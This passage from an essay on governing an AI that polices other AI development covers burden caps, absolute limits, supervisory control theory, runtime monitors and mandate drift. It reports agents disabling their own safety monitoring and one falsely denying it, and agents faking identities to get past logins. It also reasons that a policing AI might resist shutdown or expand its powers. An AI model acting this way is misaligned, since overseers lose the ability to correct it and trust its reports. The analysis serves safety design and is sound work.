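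The main problem with counting the risk from the policing AI itself is that nobody can estimate it to within 1 in 50,000. The policing AI might also make the estimate, and would have reason to choose a low figure. Counting this risk still means that nobody can justify harsh measures by the size of the catastrophe alone, although such an uncertain estimate can't prove those measures wrong. A mandate could require independent estimates of both risks, and forbid the harsher measure when the safety it adds is smaller than the uncertainty about the danger it brings.

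### Capping the burden or the stakes

A mandate can also limit the burden directly. Under a cap of 200 lawful project-days a year, the only policies in the table that the AI could adopt are inspecting flagged runs and doing nothing. Raising its estimate of r would not let it exceed the cap. A second cap, on each developer's losses, would keep the AI from putting the whole burden on a few developers.

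A cap on delay implies a limit on how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a missed run. An appointing body that values preventing a missed run at a million project-days but allows only 200 project-days of delay a year is accepting 0.73 missed runs, which its stated valuation would never allow. It should at least notice this contradiction. A fixed cap also becomes stricter as the industry grows. With twice as many runs of both kinds, the same policy would cause 228 project-days of delay, so the AI would have to leave some flagged runs uninspected to stay under the cap. A cap on the average delay per lawful run would avoid this.

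If the danger really is extinction, the cap may be far too low. The appointing body could raise it after a public argument, but the delay is a drawback of this approach.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, suggest limiting the other side of the comparison. Like Armstrong and Levinstein, they would cap the AI's task reward, in their case to protect people's rights. For a policing AI, this would mean capping the penalty for a missed run. If the cap were 40,000 project-days, the AI could suspend every flagged run but could never hold up all 10,000.

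Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a bound can distort an AI's attitude to risk. In their example, an AI's owner wants as many happy descendants as possible. If 100 descendants score 90 points and 1,000 score 99, the AI will prefer a 50% chance of 100 to a 25% chance of 1,000, though the owner may prefer the reverse. A policing AI with a similar scale would treat the death of everyone as only slightly worse than the death of a few million people, and might therefore focus on smaller but more likely disasters. A cap on burden seems better because it restricts what the AI does to others and still lets it rank dangers correctly.

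### Acts that no danger would justify

More broadly, Bajgar and Horenovsky propose making negative human rights the outer limit on what AI systems may do. Negative rights, such as the right to life, protect people from interference, while positive rights entitle them to something, such as education. An AI would learn to predict how likely a court or similar body would be to find that a planned act violated someone's rights, and would drop the plan if that likelihood was too high.

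The tolerable chance has to be extremely low but not zero, since nearly every act carries some tiny risk and the AI would otherwise be unable to do anything. As a rough comparison, Bajgar and Horenovsky calculate that Americans tolerate about 1.3 road deaths a year for every 10,000 vehicles, although they hope that AI can do much better. Below the threshold, a penalty would still steer the AI towards safer plans. They set the size of the penalty for a violation at:

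penalty = R ÷ p

Here R is the most reward the AI can earn for its task. The paper defines p as the probability with which the AI should respect the right, but the formula works only if p is the chance of a violation that people will tolerate. If p were 99.9%, the penalty would be about R, and the AI could still gain from a plan with a 50% chance of violating the right. If p is one in a million, the penalty is a million times R, and no plan with a higher chance of a violation is worth it.

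This is harder to apply to policing than to most other work. Suspending a run or seizing chips interferes with property, a right that Bajgar and Horenovsky expect any list to include. Only a few human rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are absolute. Most, including property, are qualified, meaning that authorities may restrict them for good enough reasons, which courts often judge by proportionality. A right to property would therefore bring the drafter back to weighing burdens against benefits. Bajgar and Horenovsky also set aside military and security uses of AI as a more complicated case, and policing other AI would often be such a use.

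The drafter would have to choose a short list of absolute limits. For example, a policing AI might be forbidden to kill or deliberately injure anyone, threaten a developer's family, cut off equipment that keeps people alive, or fabricate evidence. These limits would hold even in an emergency, whatever the consequences of keeping to them. Every measure on the ladder, including destroying hardware, would still be available within them.

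An absolute limit on killing would give a terrible result if killing one saboteur would save everyone. But mistakes would be far more common than real cases. Suppose that one in 10,000 grave alarms is real, and that the AI recognises 95% of the real ones and mistakes 1% of the others for real ones. If it killed whenever it was convinced, it would kill about 105 people by mistake for each time it was right. Yet if extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, even that record looks acceptable, so the error rate alone can't justify an absolute limit.

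A better argument for fixed limits is that if an AI is willing to do anything to prevent extinction, anyone who can persuade it that extinction is near can make it do whatever they want. A rival could forge transcripts and use the AI to attack a competitor. With fixed limits, the forger might still get the competitor's run suspended, but could not get anyone killed. The limits would bind only the AI, so human police would keep their powers and could examine the evidence themselves.

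Fixed limits also help where general caution leads to bad decisions. When an AI is unsure whether a plan is permissible, Bajgar and Horenovsky say it should ask a human or choose something clearly allowed, which may mean doing nothing if that is safe. One way to build in this caution is to make the AI prefer the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. But for a policing AI, the worst outcome of waiting is often extinction, so this rule would push it to act almost every time.

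Even an absolute limit needs careful wording. An AI that treats limits as obstacles will look for the closest plan that the wording doesn't forbid. If it is forbidden to injure an engineer, it might cut off the heating in his home in January. Bajgar and Horenovsky would make respect for rights part of the goal that the AI learns and state the rights in general terms. General terms rule out more of these plans but leave more to interpret, and Bajgar and Horenovsky would give the final say to courts or a specialised agency.

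## Building a mechanism that blocks nothing more than it must

A policing AI that has a penalty for missed runs and a list of fixed limits still needs a mechanism to apply them. In the 1980s, engineers found an exact solution to a version of this problem for one class of systems. Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory of how to keep a system within set rules while blocking as little as possible. They had factories, traffic and computer networks in mind. The rules are yes-or-no, with no penalties or probabilities.

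### The supervisor that blocks least

The theory describes a system as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting work or breaking down. An outside controller, called the supervisor, can block some events (the start) but not others (the breakdown). Based on the events so far, it selects which blockable events to allow next. It must keep the system out of specified forbidden states and always leave it able to finish its task.

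Wonham, Cai and Rudie point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that a supervisor could often keep a system out of forbidden states by blocking everything it can. The goal in supervisory control theory is therefore the maximally permissive supervisor, which blocks only what it must to keep the system out of those states.

If the supervisor sees every event and any safe supervisor exists, there is exactly one maximally permissive answer. To see why, let L be every sequence of events that the system could produce without a supervisor, K the sequences that the supervisor allows (including their beginnings), and Σᵤ the events it cannot block. It can enforce K only if:

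KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

When an unblockable event follows an allowed sequence, the resulting sequence must also be allowed. If two sets of sequences pass this test, their union does too, because every sequence in the union comes from one of the two sets, and that set already includes the result of any unblockable event that might follow. Combining all the safe sets that pass therefore gives the largest such set.

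In supervisory control theory, no safe supervisor can allow a step that the maximally permissive one blocks. Courts have no such guarantee, because there might always be a milder measure that no lawyer has thought of. The theory also avoids the argument over whether a milder measure would be equally effective, because it only compares supervisors that never let the system enter a forbidden state.

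Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the result with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can close any door except one. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. In the solution, whichever animal leaves its room first may explore while the other stays shut in. If the cat leaves first, it can enter every room except the mouse's.

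No safe supervisor could give the pair more freedom, but the arrangement may still be bad for the mouse. In this theory, freedom means the set of event sequences that remain possible, regardless of who benefits from them. A policing AI built this way might let the first developer to expand continue while holding back all the others. If the appointing body wants developers to take turns, it has to make that a rule.

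### When the last step cannot be blocked

A policing AI's powers affect what it must prohibit. In an invented example, a project starts out licensed, may move on to scaling (training with much more computing power), and from there may enter a prohibited state. The policing AI sees every step.

| Steps the AI can block | What it blocks | Where the project may go |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The step from scaling to prohibited | Licensed and scaling |
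| Only the step from licensed to scaling | That step | Licensed |
| Neither | The licence itself | Nowhere |

The last step might be impossible to block because a model can cross the line during a run, without the developer requesting anything. The AI then has to forbid scaling, even though scaling is harmless in itself, because it can't prevent what may come next.

The general method works backwards from the forbidden states. Let W₀ be all the other states. Then repeat:

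Wⱼ₊₁ = Wⱼ minus every state from which an unblockable event leads outside Wⱼ

In the middle row, W₀ contains the states licensed and scaling. The first round removes scaling, the second removes nothing, and the calculation stops. The supervisor then blocks every step that leaves the remaining set. A full version also removes states from which the project could never finish and repeats both kinds of removal until nothing changes.

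*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this method to an AI agent that tests and releases software. Nothing may go live while an incident has frozen releases. In one version of their model, a release that has started finishes on its own, and an incident could happen in the meantime. They calculated that no safe supervisor could let the agent start any release. Gu and Zhu then split the release into two stages, with a final "publish" step that the supervisor can refuse. With this change, the supervisor could allow 30 of the 32 possible states and had to rule out only the two forbidden ones.

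A mechanism that can stop a project at a late stage leaves projects much more freedom. If chips need a new licence every hour, as they might under Aguirre's proposal, a policing AI can let a project scale up and withhold the licence only before the last step. Without such chips, it may have to prohibit scaling altogether. But stopping projects late lets them come much closer to the forbidden state, so a failure of the mechanism does more harm. It also gives whoever controls the mechanism power over every project that reaches that stage.

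In some systems, a supervisor can intervene late in a different way, by forcing certain events that pre-empt ones it cannot block. Reniers and Cai (2024) prove in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists in this setting. A policing AI with this power could allow scaling and shut a run down just before the model crossed the limit. This requires the shutdown to always come first, which is a strong assumption for a model that can copy itself in seconds.

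### Projects that look alike

So far the policing AI has seen everything. Suppose instead that it sees only power readings, and that two projects at the scaling stage have identical ones. One project is designing drugs and its next step is harmless, but the other's next step is prohibited. The AI can't tell them apart, so it must block both steps or neither, and only blocking both is safe.

In Ramadge and Wonham's example of partial observation, two vehicles run on a one-way track with four sections. The vehicles must never be in the same section, but the supervisor can't detect one of the crossings between sections. The supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham calculate keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section, and it leaves one of the stoplights unused.

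Partial observation can also leave no single best answer. For example, a project might become dangerous only if it has both a very large cluster and a certain training method, which is available in an online archive. The AI can see clusters grow and can refuse permission for them to do so. It can also cut off the developer's access to the method, but if it leaves access open, it can't tell whether the developer has downloaded it.

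If the archive kept a log, the AI could let the developer either download the method or expand its cluster, but not both. Without a log, the AI has two safe policies. It can cut off access to the archive and allow the larger cluster, or leave access open and refuse the larger cluster. Each policy allows something the other forbids, so neither is the least restrictive. Allowing everything that either policy allows, which worked under full observation, would let the developer download the method unseen and then expand.

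Someone therefore has to decide which freedom matters more, a choice that can't be made on mathematical grounds. A small startup would probably rather keep the method, while a cloud company would probably rather keep the cluster. Wonham and colleagues add that designers generally have no idea where to look for even one of these solutions. Stricter conditions restore a unique solution that is often feasible to compute, but it may block more than necessary.

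Less surveillance can mean wider prohibition. Suppose 100 projects ask to take the next step, the step is prohibited for 10 of them, and the AI must stop all 10. If it sees only power readings and they all look the same, it has to stop all 100 projects, including 90 lawful ones. If it can also see what kind of data each project uses, and this clears 60 of the lawful projects, it still has to stop the other 30 lawful ones. If it reads everyone's code and plans, it may be able to stop only the 10, but it will have gone through the secrets of 90 innocent developers.

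*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a statistical result for checks that make mistakes. For a single decision and a fixed rate of missed violations, adding information can never raise the lowest achievable rate of wrongful blocks, but it may not lower that rate either. If the extra information doesn't help to tell lawful projects from prohibited ones, collecting it adds a burden without reducing wrongful blocks. A mandate could reasonably require the policing AI to show, before it collects a new kind of data, how many lawful projects the data would keep from being blocked.

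A drafter who tries to minimise surveillance and prohibition separately will run into difficulty, because reducing one can increase the other. A ban on reading developers' code, for example, could force the AI to stop projects that a quick look would have cleared. One answer is to let each developer choose between staying below a low limit unobserved and accepting inspection in return for a higher limit. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has something of this structure, since it leaves small training runs free of oversight. Developers may still feel pressure to accept inspection if all their competitors do and pull ahead. Inspection methods that protect secrets would make accepting easier.

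### The same idea in software

Computer scientists have several related ideas of minimal interference. One comes from runtime enforcement, in which a program checks another program's actions while that program runs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker developed much of the theory in the 2000s, and Ray adapts it to AI agents. A check is sound if nothing it lets through breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing when all the agent's proposals comply.

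Transparency is a weaker guarantee than maximal permissiveness. It protects an agent whose proposals are all lawful, but after one unlawful proposal, a transparent check could block everything else the agent does. Developers are bound to make an unlawful request now and then, perhaps by mistake, so a policing AI's mandate should require maximal permissiveness.

A check that can only allow or block actions also can't enforce a duty to do something later. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. Once the money has been sent, the check can't recall it or make anyone confirm the payment. A rule that the police must eventually return seized chips has the same weakness. A suspension that lapses unless someone renews it is easier to enforce, because the check only has to refuse the renewal.

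Safety filters, which come from robotics and control engineering, adjust an action instead of rejecting it. If the operator proposes action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that solves:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to u keeping the system in its safe set

A safety filter on a car would brake just enough to avoid hitting a wall. On a training run, it would slow the run to the fastest safe rate, which is less restrictive than suspending it. Shielding applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Designers work out in advance which actions are unsafe in each state, and the shield removes or replaces only those actions.

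The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, says that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. A drafter can apply it to the policing AI as well as the AI it polices. Gu and Zhu refine the principle by making permissions run out. In their design, an approval works like a token that the action uses up. If an inspector's approval were such a token, the policing AI could suspend one run and would have to ask again before suspending another. An approval stored as a "yes" in a database could authorise any number of suspensions.

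A supervisor that blocks as little as possible at each step can still slow an agent down more overall. In an example from Gu and Zhu, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a room that is safe in itself but where it may repeatedly attempt a forbidden action. The maximally permissive supervisor lets it in and refuses each forbidden attempt, while a stricter one keeps it out. If the agent tries to enter half the time, and once inside attempts the forbidden action 99% of the time, it needs an average of 51 requests to reach the goal under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the strict one.

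The comparison depends on predicting the agent's behavior correctly. If the agent tries to enter the room 99% of the time but almost never misbehaves inside, it must make 100 requests under the strict supervisor and 2 under the permissive one. Neither supervisor allows the forbidden action, so a wrong prediction wastes effort but doesn't reduce safety.

Counting requests also leaves out the value of access to the room. That doesn't matter for a software agent that uses the room only to reach its goal. But a laboratory loses something valuable if the policing AI bars it from a whole field of research because it is expected to keep making forbidden requests there. A policing AI should probably offer that kind of restriction as an option the developer can decline.

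### Monitors that predict and intervene

Supervisors in the older theory need a complete list of states and events, which nobody has for a language model working with email and files. Recent work tries to predict violations from the agent's behaviour instead.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks, for a total of 357 runs. They studied violations that build up from innocent steps, as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary to an outsider. They assigned each step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the data the agent had seen, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They then used 285 of the runs to estimate the chance of moving from each level to the next, separately for each kind of task.

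On the other 72 runs, their monitor flagged 94.7% of those that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori also found "points of no return" in communication tasks, where an agent that had reached even the second level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

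These results are less impressive than they look, because a much simpler rule does about as well as the monitor. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones. A rule that flagged only communication and data-handling tasks, before they began, would have caught 97% of all the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The monitor may therefore have learned little beyond which kinds of task are risky, and a policing AI that worked this way would in effect treat every agent doing a risky kind of task as a suspect. The monitor also couldn't read the emails, so in some of the runs counted as violations, the agent may have properly removed the private details.

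*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) divides the work differently. A language model labels each event, for example "payment confirmed", and a logic program checks the labels against rules about order and timing, such as "do not ship before payment". The reason is that language models are poor at following rules over long stretches. Smaller models became less accurate when two events connected by a simple rule were more than about ten steps apart, and with longer gaps they did little better than guessing. The most advanced models tested handled the simple rule but had the same trouble with a more complex one.

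Their monitor also samples how the agent might continue over the next three steps and intervenes if a violation seems likely enough. It can draw five possible actions and pick the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent of the rule it is about to break, or hand the next move to a copy of the model whose only instructions are to obey the rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested this on deliveries by truck, cooking in a text game and simulated science experiments, with 40 runs for each method. For every model in every setting, at least one of the interventions reduced violations, and none of the methods did much harm to performance on the tasks.

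These interventions are gentler than a block, since the agent usually carries on. But the paper's definition of an intervening monitor requires only that the change not make a violation more likely. A monitor that replaced every action with "do nothing" could satisfy it. Designers who want the least restrictive intervention have to add that requirement themselves, perhaps by trying the reminder first and using the substitute model only if the reminder fails. They also have to choose how likely a violation must be before the monitor acts, which Dhodapkar and Pishori rightly call a policy decision.

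Blocking unsafe actions can help an agent complete its task. In a test reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), simple, fixed checks made agents both safer and more successful, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted data the agents needed. But in Ray's experiments, one check blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), even with systems that intercept up to 94% of unsafe actions, agents mostly finish fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often look for another unsafe route or make up a user's identity to get past a login.

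Developers would look for other routes too. If a policing AI refuses a developer a large cluster, the developer may rent ten small ones instead. According to the survey, runtime monitors guarantee safety for only one or a few steps ahead, whereas Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor is safe against every possible sequence of events. The supervisor can guarantee this because someone has written down all the possible sequences.

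### What the mathematics takes for granted

Gu and Zhu list the conditions that must hold for a proof about a model to protect the real system. The model must start in the right state and stay in step with events, its list of forbidden states must be complete, and nothing important may bypass the supervisor. The guarantee fails if, for instance, an agent calls the release service directly from a command line, or the software records the deletion of a live database as the deletion of a test copy.

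A company can come fairly close to meeting these conditions for its own agents, because it controls the computers they run on. Meeting them across competing developers is much harder, because a hidden cluster bypasses the supervisor and nobody outside a laboratory has an accurate model of what goes on inside it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents to try to reconstruct how a typical leading developer controls its internal AI agents. They found no named holder for several important powers, including the power to pause or restrict deployment. The documents identify someone who can expand a deployment before an audit but nobody who can shrink one. The companies may well have filled these gaps in private, but an outside supervisor would still have to guess. When it is unclear which events somebody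 can block, the zone of prohibition grows, as it did in the licensed project example.

The number of combined states is a smaller problem than it first appears. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each have about ten million combined states. For ten thousand projects with three states each, the number would be almost 4,800 digits long. But if the rules apply to each project separately, each project needs only its own small supervisor. The number becomes a problem when projects can pool their chips or share a model, because the danger then depends on their combined state.

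The list of forbidden states is the hardest thing to supply. Ramadge and Wonham explicitly take the specification as given. That is reasonable in the cat-and-mouse example, but proposed limits for AI differ. A supervisor that is maximally permissive under the draft treaty would still block many runs that Aguirre's higher limit would allow. Alamdari and colleagues warn that writing a rule in formal logic involves choices about what to monitor and whose interests come first, and that these choices may not be visible in the finished formula.

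If governments can't agree on one list, each may build its own supervisor, and a project would then need permission from all of them. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors can together bring a system to a standstill even if each alone would let it finish its task. Suppose an American system lets a paused run resume only after foreign inspectors have seen the code, and a Chinese one lets foreigners see the code only after the run has resumed. The developer could restart the run under either rule alone but not under both, even though neither government meant to prohibit it.

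## Keeping the mandate from expanding

A supervisor of the kind Ramadge and Wonham describe blocks only what its list of forbidden states requires. If someone lengthens the list or reads it more broadly, the same supervisor blocks more. Mandate drift, the growth of a power beyond its original purpose, has happened to human enforcement powers often enough that anyone drafting rules for a policing AI should expect it.

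A mandate can expand without anyone deciding to expand it. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), defines function creep as a change in a data system's proper activity that transforms it imperceptibly and is therefore open to dispute. When a parliament votes to give the police a new power, the vote may be a mistake, but people can see it and object. They tend to discover function creep after it has happened.

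### Categories that widen as cases become rare

A mandate can expand without any change to its text if people start to count more things as violations. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share later fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgments of students who kept seeing plenty of blue dots didn't change.

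The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared when people judged 800 computer-generated faces. Once threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral ones as threatening. In the study closest to policing, participants judged 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

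Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. People who got no feedback widened their idea of blue, as before. When the computer showed people after each dot whether they were right, they became stricter and called fewer dots blue. They were no better at telling the colours apart, so feedback had changed only their threshold for calling a dot blue.

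For policing, that could be just as dangerous. Lyu and colleagues cite a simulated baggage search in which people missed far more of the guns and knives when weapons became rare. An inspector repeatedly told that suspicious runs were lawful may likewise approve an unlawful one. Suspensions are more likely to drift toward overuse, because nobody learns what a suspended run would have produced.

A fixed model that scores each run separately can't drift in this way, because earlier runs don't affect its scores. But designers can easily reintroduce the effect by having the model inspect a fixed share of runs. Suppose a policing AI inspects the most suspicious 1% of 10,000 training runs each year. In the first year, 50 runs are prohibited, and all of them are among the 100 it inspects. Developers then learn to comply, and the number of prohibited runs falls to 5. The AI still inspects 100 runs,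 so the number of permitted runs it inspects rises from 50 to 95, even though violations have fallen by 90%.

Retraining the AI on its own past flags could also widen what it counts as a violation, since borderline cases it flagged one year would become examples of violations the next. As violations become rare, the draft treaty's ban on anything that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence could easily expand to cover more, while a limit of 10²⁴ operations would stay the same.

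### Powers that find new uses

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which newspapers often called an anti-terrorism law, also let local councils watch people covertly to prevent or detect much lesser offences. Councils used it against littering and dog fouling. In 2008, Poole council spied on a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The family did live there, and a tribunal later ruled that the surveillance was unlawful.

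The American case seems only partly similar. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, gave police clear authority to search a home and tell the owner later, and the clause was never limited to terrorism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted about 11,000 requests for these delayed-notice warrants in the 2013 fiscal year. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and more than four in five concerned drugs. The warrants had drifted from the purpose the public had in mind while staying within the text of the law.

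Singapore's government made a much clearer promise. It told people that data from TraceTogether, its Covid contact-tracing scheme, would be used only to trace contacts. Although the promise was narrow, an older and more general law on criminal investigations overrode it. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under that law, and the police had already used the data in a murder case. After complaints, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

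Sometimes a court approves the new use. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies make communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the programme's rules once a year but did not approve each target. According to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, the approved topics were foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction until 2025, when the court also approved drug trafficking. That change was public and came with its own procedures, so it is less like function creep than Singapore's change. Still, extending an existing surveillance system to drugs was presumably easier than building a new one.

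This mechanism applies almost fully to a machine, and may be worse there. Poole council had to pay people to follow a family, but a policing AI that already holds developers' code, plans and messages could search them for tax evasion or trade secrets if someone typed a new instruction. Drawing on both kinds of case, a drafter can list the permitted purposes in the mandate itself and state that no other law gives anyone access to the data.

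### Crises, budgets and a machine without a career

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. It gains new powers in a war or depression and shrinks afterward, but it stays larger than it would otherwise have been, because officials have built new agencies and the public has become used to them. Bavaria's "impending danger" fits this pattern, since a looser standard for terrorism cases spread to general police law.

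Higgs's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how large a government would have become without the crisis. Government grew for many other reasons in the twentieth century, and steady growth interrupted by wars can look like a ratchet. Some emergency powers also disappear, as when the United States ended most of its wartime rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War.

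William Niskanen offered a different explanation in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), which is that the heads of government agencies try to make their budgets as large as possible. An agency knows what its work costs, while the legislature that pays for it mostly doesn't, so the agency can offer a whole package on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Suppose the benefit of the next inspection is a − bQ, where Q is the number already done, and each inspection costs c. The best number is the one at which the next inspection is worth exactly its cost:

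Q = (a − c) ÷ b

The agency instead pushes on until the whole package is only just worth buying, which happens at twice that number:

aQ − bQ²/2 = cQ, so Q = 2(a − c) ÷ b

If the first inspection prevents $100,000 of harm, each later one prevents $1,000 less, and every inspection costs $60,000, the best number is 40. The agency would get money for 80, and the net loss from the second 40 would cancel nearly all of the net gain from the first 40.

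Later scholars doubted much of this. Legislatures can investigate costs and ask for smaller packages. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small office with interesting work to a large one with a large budget, and James Q. Wilson found agencies turning down new tasks to protect their independence. The FBI's searches for Americans' messages in the Section 702 data fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, an official fact sheet. An agency that always wanted more work would probably not have allowed that drop, though critics dispute how the FBI counted.

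A policing AI has no salary, promotion or pension to protect, so the part of Niskanen's theory about motives doesn't apply to it directly, but the company or agency that runs it has a budget and may want a larger one. The part about information applies well, because the appointing body may know only what the AI reports about how many runs looked dangerous and how many inspections it needs. Higgs's ratchet would also work mostly through people, because frightened governments would probably widen the mandate after a serious AI accident, however the policing AI had behaved.

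A policing AI can have a reason to expand its mandate even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. If it is rewarded for preventing forbidden runs, it can earn more reward by getting encryption banned, keeping clusters small and preventing anyone from switching it off. A stronger system would presumably be better at finding such steps.

### Instructions taken as permission

A less dramatic problem is better documented so far. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents weakened the systems that monitored them. In the first, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat program, and it treated this instruction as a reason to disable the alerts.

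The second agent was moving a program to a new setting and had an existing version to copy. It removed the program's monitoring to match that version, then told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that a routine coding instruction allowed them to weaken the protections. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

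OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish the job, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is harder to explain that way. Two detailed cases can't show how common the behaviour is, but they do show that an agent can notice a safeguard, think about it and still treat an instruction about something else as permission.

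Orders to a policing AI would often leave similar room for misreading. An inspector might write "Don't disturb the hospital's staff tonight" to mean that the AI should make no calls, but the AI might conclude that it should suspend a run without notifying anyone. A mandate should therefore say that only a signed amendment, never an instruction about a particular job, can change the AI's powers or the checks on it. The alerts should also run on computers that the AI has no authority to alter, because both of OpenAI's agents misread the situation and could have misread a written rule too.

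### Expiry dates

Section 702 is a good test of whether expiry dates work. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it several times. The surveillance continued after the law lapsed on 12 June 2026.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains why. A transition clause keeps any existing order in force until its own expiry date, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Because the approval covered a whole programme instead of named targets, nearly all of the programme outlived the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the likely end date as 17 March 2027, based on a calculation by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group.

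The lapse also removed some protections for Americans abroad, because two neighbouring sections that expired at the same time had required agencies to get a court order based on probable cause before targeting them. A week before the deadline, two senators urged the government to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. An expiry clause can formally end a power while the people who want it look for another source of authority.

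Deadlines did force Congress to look at the programme, but each renewal is a chance to widen a power as well as to restrict it. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). One stopped the FBI from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. Others mostly wrote into law what the FBI's director had already ordered. But Congress also widened the definition of companies that must hand over data, reportedly to cover data centres. Critics feared that the wording could reach coffee shops and landlords, and a senator's later attempt to narrow it failed.

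The argument also becomes lopsided as a deadline approaches. In spring 2026, Congress extended the law unchanged for ten days while it argued. In November, after the law had lapsed, senior intelligence officials warned that further delay would put lives at risk. Much of the evidence for that was secret and came from the agencies that wanted the power back. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports an effort to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the arrival of a new Congress that would probably reform the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on intelligence supported an early renewal. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the bill would include the renewal.

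Expiry dates could work better for a policing AI than they have for agencies, because the AI's digital keys can stop working on the date the mandate sets. It then loses the power unless someone issues new keys. A transition period should cover only measures already under way against named targets. The limits on the AI should not expire, so that a lapse in its powers never removes a protection.

Letting all the powers lapse together would be dangerous, because a developer could schedule a forbidden run for the next day. Separate expiry dates would help; the power to observe registered clusters might last five years, and the power to seize hardware only one. An independent body should also collect the evidence for each renewal. Otherwise the appointing body would rely on a report by the system whose powers were about to end.

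### Approval from outside

Britain responded to the council cases by requiring councils, from November 2012, to get a magistrate's permission for covert surveillance. Parliament also restricted most of this surveillance to offences that carry at least six months in prison, with exceptions such as selling alcohol to children. Councils could no longer use it against people who let their dogs foul the pavement.

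Councils used the power less in the following years, but the decline had begun before 2012, after the bad publicity. The two changes also took effect together, so it is hard to know how much the magistrates contributed. The higher threshold may have reduced use more, since it removed whole categories of trivial cases before anyone had to judge them.

Case-by-case approval seems to keep numbers down. In 2025, American agencies had an estimated 606 targets under the traditional rules, which require a court to find probable cause for each one. Under Section 702, where approval is yearly and covers a whole programme, they had 349,823. The two systems cover different people, so requiring individual orders doesn't explain the whole gap, but no court could have examined 349,823 applications with any care. Judges also sometimes refuse requests. In January 2025 the court turned down one from the FBI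 because the bureau hadn't shown that each place it wanted to monitor was connected to a foreign power.

Outside approval is weakest when the reviewer depends on the agency's own records. The FBI approves its searches for Americans' messages internally, and the Justice Department audits them. By the bureau's own count, these searches dropped from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. But CyberScoop reports that one FBI tool let staff pick a person from a menu of people in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't count this as a search, so auditors who relied on its logs wouldn't have seen it.

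Glenn Gerstell, a former senior lawyer at the National Security Agency, thinks most of the uncounted searches would have met the rules, but accepts that nobody has the data to be sure. The court reportedly ruled in 2026 that they count as searches, and the government planned to appeal. So the official fall is probably largely real, but its exact size is unknown.

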